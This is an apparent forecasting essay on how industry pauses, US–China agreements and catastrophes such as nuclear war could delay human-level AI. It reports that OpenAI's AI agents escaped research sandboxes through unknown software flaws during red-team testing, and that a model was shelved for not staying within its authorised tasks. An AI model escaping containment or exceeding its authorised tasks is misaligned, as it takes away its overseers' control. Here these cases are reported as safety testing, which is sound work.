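| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November |

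OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, but it may have begun earlier. On 20 July, the company shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If OpenAI's largest run was on hold from that day, the run lost up to 39 days. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest ones waited. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run after raising the safety and security requirements for its training environment.

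The September pause was shorter but broader, since OpenAI also stopped using its frontier models internally. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

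OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Shelving a release costs the company revenue, but it delays human-level AI less than stopping the training would, because the company can still learn from the model and use it to develop the next one.

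Anthropic's latest pause is different because no incident caused it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on security. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic has also suspended the general release of new frontier models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

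Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this delay is a real sacrifice. In a comment on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. The staff transfers suggest the company is giving up something, but a gap in pretraining is a small sacrifice if the chips would have been used for other work.

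### Proposals to slow the whole industry

In his September essay, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and said an "extra year or two" before the most dangerous capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He distinguished this "pacing" from halting training. Under his proposal, each company would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees to check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

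Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have only partly kept these promises so far, because full access would also expose trade secrets. Agreements on the rate of progress are even harder. Amodei notes that some would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products.

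Employees of AI companies also called for slower development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They are in a weaker position than the biologists of 1974, who could keep the moratorium by not doing the experiments. An AI researcher who refuses to work on a training run can usually be replaced, so employees who want to slow development have to persuade their managers or threaten to quit in large numbers.

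On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These measures might reveal a reason to stop development, but they do not themselves limit its speed, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

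Two of the signatories had already resisted a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example supports delays that each company chooses for itself, but doesn't address Amodei's worry that competition makes those delays too short. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

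By November Amodei was asking Congress for a "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They suggested setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold.

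### How much time the pauses cost

When one company pauses, its competitors limit the delay. If the leader is ahead of the next company by a time g and stops for a time d, the first human-level AI arrives later by

min(d, g)

With a three-month lead, a one-year stop delays it by only three months, because the runner-up gets there first.

OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, and the company had a 40% chance of being first to human-level AI, they would have delayed the mean arrival date by at most ten days. The true delay is shorter because much of OpenAI's research continued during the first pause.

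The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no obvious slowdown. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since 2024. But OpenAI had done most of the work on Astra before the pauses. Even a complete two-week stop would reduce the gain by only about half a point, which is too little to notice in a few months of scores.

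Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, modelled Anthropic's measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In his model, a six-week delay to pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start the postponed run with better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", referring to a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays a run can lose customers while hardly changing when human-level AI arrives.

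Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again to each new model. Lifland considers two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, which is close to human-level AI.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

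These are medians of very wide distributions. They also depend on companies keeping to the waiting period throughout. The longer case also requires the waiting period to start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements. If AI contributes less to research than Lifland expects, waiting periods will delay progress less, since human researchers can carry on without the newest model.

All of these delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. If every American company slowed down together, their lead over China would limit the delay, and he puts that lead at no more than 6–12 months in most cases. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would probably require China's cooperation. thezvi is less worried about China because he doubts Chinese developers would push the frontier far on their own. If he is right, an American slowdown could delay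 human-level AI by more than the present lead suggests.

For a forecast, the pauses matter more as evidence about what companies might do later than for the weeks of delay they have caused. A 10% chance of a coordinated slowdown that delays AI by 18 months would push the mean forecast date back by almost two months. Such a slowdown is more likely if AI is advancing quickly, because capable systems cause the incidents that frighten developers. It should therefore mainly push back the early dates in a forecast, unlike a funding crash, which mainly affects the late ones.

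### When voluntary restraint lasts

Several things made it easier for the biologists to pause in 1974. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew each other and depended on the same few funders. An accident would probably have infected the researchers first. The moratorium covered a narrow set of experiments and had a date for review. There was not yet an industry selling the results, so a scientist who waited seven months might lose credit for a discovery but would not lose a company.

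Only a few companies can train the most capable AI systems, so money is a bigger obstacle to a voluntary pause than the number of companies involved. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. In November it went public and raised $81.3 billion, and its investors will expect new products. UNN attributes the choice of a 14-day waiting period, instead of the 60–90 days Amodei recommends, to this kind of pressure.

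A clear condition for resuming makes a pause easier to start, because the company can estimate the cost in advance. It also tends to keep the pause short. In September, OpenAI needed to repair its security, which took 11 days. Researchers have no comparable test for whether a much more capable system will reliably do what people want, so a company that waited for one could wait years while its competitors continued.

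OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". If each company would wait as long as the others did, outside evaluators could solve much of this problem by confirming that they were all waiting. If some would rather take the lead while the others wait, there will also need to be a penalty for doing so. Amodei seems to expect that some would, since he now wants Congress to make the rules binding.

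## An international agreement to halt or slow AI

Rivals soon catch up with a country that pauses alone, just as they do with a company. An agreement between the United States and China could delay AI for much longer, since the two countries have more than 80% of the AI compute installed since 2022 and nearly all the leading developers. Two groups have published detailed proposals. One proposal would halt progress until researchers know how to make more capable AI safe, which could take decades. The other would let AI develop slowly to the level of top human experts and then pause for about five years. Both are mainly meant to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at all intellectual work.

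### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect another country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The draft therefore aims to include every country, with the United States and China in charge. A technical body would run the system, and either country could veto its decisions.

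The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running the models they already have but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses.

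Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move it to a declared data centre within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster below the limit would be of little use for a banned training run. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because few companies make them. Finding existing chips is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

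The most controversial part of the draft is its ban on research that makes frontier AI more capable. Without the ban, if training methods became three times as efficient each year, a training run at the draft's computing limit could match GPT-4's in less than three years. A single discovery could also bring several years' worth of ordinary progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2.

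To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But weapons programmes need materials and facilities that inspectors can look for, while a researcher can work on a new training method with a few chips. The research ban therefore seems much harder to enforce than the limits on chips.

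The proposed halt has no end date. It might end once researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It describes, year by year, what would happen if the American government handled AI as well as the group can imagine. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to regulate AI jointly. They pause AI development in 2035 and resume it in 2040, and superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

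The plan delays human-level AI by less than that. *plan a by ai 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, notes that the pause begins when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks, which is a higher bar than human-level AI, so the pause itself doesn't delay human-level AI. The delay comes from slower progress between 2029 and 2035. If human-level AI would otherwise have arrived in 2029 or 2030, the plan postpones it by at most six years, and probably somewhat less.

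The two governments begin by taking joint control of new chips and locating existing ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, the AI Futures Project expects the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. The chips go to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing. The necessary monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but the author expects it to take only one or two years to develop.

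Under the plan, both countries would raise the permitted level of capability together in the early 2030s. Existing companies would still train the models and sell access to them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who wrote up Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that companies would have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. During the pause, large numbers of expert-level AI systems would work on alignment under close guard.

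| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No runs above 10^24 operations | A shared limit on capability, rising until about 2035 |
| Chips | Monitored, with a possible cap on production | Monitored, but total compute keeps growing |
| Research | Ban on most work to improve frontier AI | Open publication |
| Length | Until AI is safe to develop, possibly decades | Slower progress from 2029, pause from 2035 to 2040 |

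Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not pausing longer. First, arms-control agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. Second, chips and methods keep improving, so a dangerous system might eventually need only the computing power of a university laboratory, and inspectors could not search every laboratory. Finally, a longer pause would prolong the world's exposure to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics.

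In the discussion below the announcement, Kokotajlo wrote that Plan S, a pause of several decades, might even be better than Plan A. A contributor to the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of compute and let methods improve, and guessed that this could gain 15–30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project chose nearly the opposite, letting compute grow while trying to slow improvements in methods.

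### Gan's model of a pause

Letting compute grow during a pause has a cost. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that leads in AI and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps a great deal when the gap is wide and hardly at all when the gap is narrow:

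follower's speed = own research + 0.106 × gap

If the leader halts and the follower keeps going, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it must close the last part of the gap largely through its own research.

In a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The follower stays as far behind as before, but the time it would need to catch up if it secretly resumed research falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. An outsider who looked only at the two countries' best models would not see this change.

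Inspectors therefore have less and less time to discover a breach. To find out how long both countries would keep paying for the inspections, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors discover the breach in time, the other country resumes as well and the race is on. With a probability q of timely discovery, cheating is worth on average

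q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

The expected value of breaking the agreement falls to 2.5, the value of keeping to it, when q, the chance that inspectors catch a breach, is about 32%. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every breach, but as the follower needs less time to catch up, inspectors have to work faster to achieve even 32%. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, 1.5 covers enough inspections only if the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. After month 18.9 the follower would need less time than that, and enough monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

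If monitoring costs twice as much, neither country would pay for enough of it even on the first day. If it costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. The model stops applying at that point, but the agreement doesn't fail, because a cheating follower could no longer catch up before the leader resumed on schedule.

Smaller changes also affect how long cooperation lasts. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after discovering that the other country has cheated, cooperation holds only to month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, each gains more from a pause and cooperation holds to month 25.5. Two countries with equal compute and AI could agree to a pause only if a country that cheated would need many months of secret work to gain a decisive lead. If it needed twelve months, cooperation would hold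 to month 12.4.

These inputs are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and he writes that no evidence guides some of the national values. So month 18.9 is not an estimate of how long a real agreement would last. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it in a war. In his example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the leader resumes after 36 months and still reaches top-expert AI first, so a country that cares only about finishing first would have no reason to cheat.

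Gan's estimates in months also don't apply directly to Plan A, because his pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A pauses at the top-expert level, where his model ends. But the underlying problem applies to any agreement that freezes AI while letting compute grow, unless inspections become faster or cheaper too.

### How much of a pause remains as delay

Even if nobody cheats, the chips stored up during a pause (the hardware overhang) shorten the delay it achieves. Gan doesn't calculate by how much, so the arithmetic from here on is not his, though it starts from his equation for progress:

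dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability of AI, K is total compute and x is the share that goes to research. Gan sets ε at 1/2, which makes the speed of research grow with the square root of compute. The factor φ(F) allows for more capable AI speeding up research. Writing R for research capacity, (xK)^ε, and dividing both sides by φ(F) gives

dF/φ(F) = R dt

The left side depends only on the starting and finishing levels of capability, so a pause doesn't change the total work to be done. If R doubles every year, T years of full-speed research accomplish work proportional to 2^T − 1. After a pause of P years, research capacity is 2^P times as large. The remaining work then takes τ years, where

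2^P × (2^τ − 1) = 2^T − 1

Solving for τ gives

τ = log₂(1 + (2^T − 1)/2^P)

Suppose top-expert AI is 18 months away when a 24-month pause begins. T is 1.5 years and P is 2 years, so τ is 0.54 years, or about 6.5 months. The AI arrives after 24 + 6.5 = 30.5 months instead of 18, a delay of about 12.5 months. Developers make up nearly half of the pause because they have four times the research capacity when it ends.

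The delay depends strongly on when the pause begins:

| Full-speed work left when the pause begins | Delay from a 1-year pause | Delay from a 2-year pause | Delay from a 5-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 months | 22 months | 57 months |
| 18 months | 5 months | 12.5 months | 43 months |
| 4 years | 1 month | 3 months | 19 months |

A late pause would delay human-level AI by nearly the pause's full length, but an early one would delay it only a little, because with research capacity doubling every year, developers would have done most of the work near the end anyway. But developers can't be sure how much work remains, so waiting for the best moment risks missing it, which is why Scher and colleagues argue for stopping now.

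The calculation assumes that compute grows as fast during the pause as it would have without one. Investors might buy fewer chips if companies couldn't train better models with them. If research capacity doubled every two years during the pause, the two-year pause in the example would delay AI by 17 months. If it didn't grow at all, the delay would be the full 24 months. But researchers would probably find better methods during a real pause, through small experiments or on paper, which would shorten the delay. MIRI's draft tries to prevent both growth in compute and better methods from shortening the delay. It bans the research and lets the two governments cap the production of AI chips.

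### Objections and replies

One objection is that a country could hide some of its chips and continue in secret. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Gan's equation gives a similar estimate. If a country would normally use half its compute for research, a secret project that uses all of its 1.5% for research has 3% of the normal research compute. Under the square-root rule, it works at about 17% of the normal speed. Work that would have taken 18 months at full speed with growing research capacity would take the secret project about fifteen years if it got no new chips. But the project could use whatever the open laboratories publish, and Plan A requires them to publish a great deal.

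For that reason, one critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict the spread of new ideas. He feared that somebody would discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though he was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them. Another participant pointed out that secrecy could make the agreement less stable, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew the efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing. But in these replies, neither explained how the agreement would survive if such a method were published.

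Monitoring would also be intrusive. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have continuous access to data centres and could examine training code and data but not remove them. Companies would keep ownership of their chips. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The harm to national security may be greater than the expense. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can put a country at risk. AI data centres will probably do military work too, and an inspector who can rule out forbidden training may learn something about that military work. Gan leaves this risk out of his monitoring cost, so his dates may be too late.

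Caplan's warning that fear of global dangers could lead to a world government applies here. Plan A tries to avoid this by having each country regulate its own companies while other countries verify the results, and MIRI's draft gives both leading powers a veto. Neither would create a world government, but MIRI's draft would let the coalition disrupt dangerous projects in countries that never signed.

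Supporters of faster AI development object that any delay means more deaths and less wealth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". In Plan A, annual economic growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Astral Codex Ten argues that Plan A would bring a cure for cancer sooner than critics expect one without it. This argument holds only if AI is as powerful as Kokotajlo's group believes, and only for a plan that allows expert-level AI in the 2030s. MIRI's draft would keep current models available and make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but a halt lasting decades would give up most of the growth projected in Plan A.

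The most serious objection is that a failed agreement could lead to a faster race than the one it prevented. Kokotajlo accepts this, saying in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that after a collapse, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. By Gan's equation, ten times the compute would shorten 18 months of remaining work to about eight months, and a hundred times would shorten it to about three. Laboratories and governments would have much less time to notice a problem and react.

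Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built since the agreement if it collapses. But a country planning to break the agreement would especially want to keep those data centres, so each side would need to be able to disable the other's chips without its permission, or bomb the buildings. Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to strike, which might deter a country from cheating. A cap on new chips seems more reliable, since nobody has to destroy anything in a crisis, but it would give up much of the growth in Plan A.

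Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence.

### Washington and Beijing after the Shenzhen meeting

The Astral Codex Ten post gives reasons China might agree to Plan A. Its government has similar worries about losing control of AI, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States has a reason to refuse because it is ahead. In the scenario, American leaders change their minds after several alarming advances convince them that they can't control AI while the race continues.

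Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow AI development. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, and met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This is the US account of what Xi accepted, but it is consistent with Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

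A rule about military decisions would not limit how large a model either country may train. Bessent said it would not affect their competition for supremacy in AI, and that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He also defended the tighter limits on chips and remote access, and said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it can buy with a licence because it wants to build its own. A separate Chinese supply would make a joint system harder to set up, because Plan A depends on both countries supervising the same few chipmakers, and inspectors would have more factories to watch.

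China's government has talked more about international cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but a month later the government published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. A government could support both common safety standards and rapid development, so the proposal is weak evidence that China would accept a pause.

Still, regular contact between the two governments could make a later agreement easier. Kokotajlo expects Plan A to resemble, in practice, the daily coordination between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War more than a single treaty. Those two countries also distrusted each other, but they had a common enemy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants an agreement among all major powers, beginning with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.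 Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that the American rules would also slow Chinese developers, who rely heavily on American advances.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the people who wrote the scenario put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2029 and the plan would delay it by five years, that chance moves the mean arrival date back by three months to a year. Both governments' current positions suggest the lower end of that range. A halt like the one MIRI proposes is less likely but would last longer. A 2% chance of a twenty-year halt would move the mean by about five months, as much as an 8% chance of Plan A. Neither would move the median much. An agreement is more likely if AI alarms governments before it reaches human level, and it can't delay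 systems that arrive before it is signed.

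## Nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes

A catastrophe may destroy factories or kill the people who run them, unlike a pause or an agreement, which leaves factories and laboratories in place so that people can resume work when they choose. The most recent global disaster, the COVID-19 pandemic, did not destroy factories or kill their workers on a large scale, and AI progress did not visibly slow.

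### COVID-19 and the supply of chips

The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021, equal to 0.2% of the world's population. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its old peak the next year. It has fallen six times since 1960 and each time passed its earlier peak within two years, according to World Bank figures cited in the end notes to the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*.

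The chip industry sold more chips each year during the COVID-19 pandemic, despite a shortage. Sales rose from $412 billion in 2019 to $440 billion in 2020 and $556 billion in 2021, but demand grew faster. Carmakers cancelled orders in spring 2020 because they expected a slump, and foundries gave the capacity to makers of laptops and servers. When car sales recovered, the carmakers had to wait. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $3.0 billion in the year to January 2020 to $10.6 billion two years later, though part of the increase came from buying a networking company. Taiwan had fewer than a thousand known infections in 2020, and its fabs stayed open.

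The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted AI research less than research in other fields. In an April 2020 survey, scientists in Europe and the United States reported working about 54 hours a week, down from 61. Those who needed a laboratory bench lost the most time, whereas AI researchers could use a data centre from home. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to 9,500 in 2020. They fell to 9,100 in 2021, perhaps as a late effect of the pandemic, and reached 10,400 in 2022.

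Training compute also kept growing. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) examined 123 notable AI systems and found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2022. For the largest systems it doubled about every ten months, but that slower growth may be noise. The paper also cites an analyst who thought growth had stalled, because GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest system of 2017. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, so nearly all of that apparent stall came before the pandemic.

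These data could still hide a short delay. If the pandemic had set every developer back by three months, later systems would have used about 30% less compute than the trend predicts. Nobody would notice a drop of that size, because the compute used by systems from the same year differs by factors of thousands. The data are better evidence against a delay of a year or more.

COVID-19 was also a mild test of how a pandemic affects AI progress. It mostly spared people of working age, and central banks responded by cutting interest rates, which made it cheaper for technology companies to expand. A disease that killed a tenth of the world's engineers could have a very different effect.

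### The Second World War and the first electronic computers

The Second World War killed about 2.6% of the world's population, according to MacAskill's notes, yet it sped up computing. In 1943 the US Army commissioned ENIAC, an electronic computer for calculating artillery tables. By the end of 1945 it could do 5,000 additions a second. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical machine that IBM had agreed to build before the United States entered the war, could do about three. British codebreakers began using another electronic machine, Colossus, in early 1944. Engineers working on radar also learned to purify germanium and silicon, which helped Bell Labs invent the transistor in 1947.

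The Second World War set back other computing projects. John Atanasoff left an almost finished electronic calculator in Iowa in 1942 to work for the navy. Bombs destroyed Konrad Zuse's programmable computer in Berlin in 1943. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so few later designers could learn from it. The war probably brought electronic computing forward by a few years at most, since Atanasoff had already shown that vacuum tubes could do arithmetic and ENIAC cost only about half a million dollars.

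World War II helped American computing because the country's factories were out of the enemy's reach and many firms already made vacuum tubes for radios. Kokotajlo notes that a catastrophe might draw attention to projects that help people deal with it. But AI chips come from far fewer suppliers, so extra money for AI would buy few chips if a nuclear war had closed the fabs.

### Famine after a nuclear war

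Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires. If the soot rose into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it could block sunlight for years. In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists modelled the effects of six different amounts of soot and estimated how many people would have no food at the end of the second year.

| War | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
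|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 16–37 | 52–127 million | 0.9–2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures are for the world of 2010, when the countries studied had 6.7 billion people. In the largest war scenario, cropland cools by almost 15°C, and the main crops yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. The climate takes about a decade to recover.

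The death tolls depend heavily on how people respond. The team assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat half the grain now fed to animals, and that as many people as possible get enough food to live on while the rest get none. If people ate all the feed grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, everyone could survive even the war with 47 million tonnes of soot. The team left out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods such as seaweed, which would reduce deaths, as well as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase them.

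Researchers mainly dispute the amount of soot. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. Critics replied that the Los Alamos researchers had modelled a suburb with little to burn. Recent wildfires in Canada and Australia sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise higher, as the famine models predict. But those fires produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table.

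### What AI would lose, and how long its chips would last

A war between India and Pakistan would not hit any leading chip factory, so its effect on AI would depend on how much soot from its fires reduced harvests elsewhere. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the United States would have more food than in 2010 if people ate half the grain grown for livestock. With 16 million tonnes, it would have about as much as in 2010, while China would have 41% less. With 47 million tonnes, both countries would lose about four fifths of their food, and few people would still be training AI models. Taiwan imports most of its food, so export bans might stop its chip factories before food shortages affected American AI labs.

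The largest war would also destroy much of the industry, because the scenario includes strikes on the United States, China, Japan and Germany. A fab that survived would still need steady electricity, very pure chemicals and spare parts from countries that had stopped trading. Large grid transformers take years to replace even in peacetime. Many specialists would die, and no investors would pay for rebuilding until governments and banks worked again.

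Chips might be the smallest shortage at first. The world had the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, judging by China's stock and its share of the total. If 1% survived and ran at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year, five times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4. They would need about 340 megawatts, which one medium-sized power station can supply. But survivors would have more urgent uses for the electricity. Australia and New Zealand, which the famine models suggest would have the most food, also have few of the chips.

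Surviving chips would wear out slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost 9% of its chips a year and half of them in about seven years. The true rate is lower, since many faulty chips work again after a restart. If 5% failed each year, half would last more than thirteen years. Owners could take parts from broken machines, but they would run out of fans, pumps and power supplies. The models might be lost sooner, because flash drives can lose data within a few years without power. Some of today's hardware could therefore outlast a nuclear winter, but it would be useless after a century of collapse.

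### Estimates of recovery from collapse

Luisa Rodriguez has studied whether humanity would survive a collapse. By collapse she means that nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, electricity and government, produce little or nothing for more than six months. She doubts this would happen even if a disease killed half of humanity, because the four billion survivors could keep the systems going in some places. Other experts are less optimistic. One told her that some researchers expect the world economy to fail once 40% of people have died or stopped working.

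Rodriguez thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely even if 99.99% of people died, mainly because survivors would live in many scattered groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, so a decade of cold that affected everyone would make extinction more likely than that.

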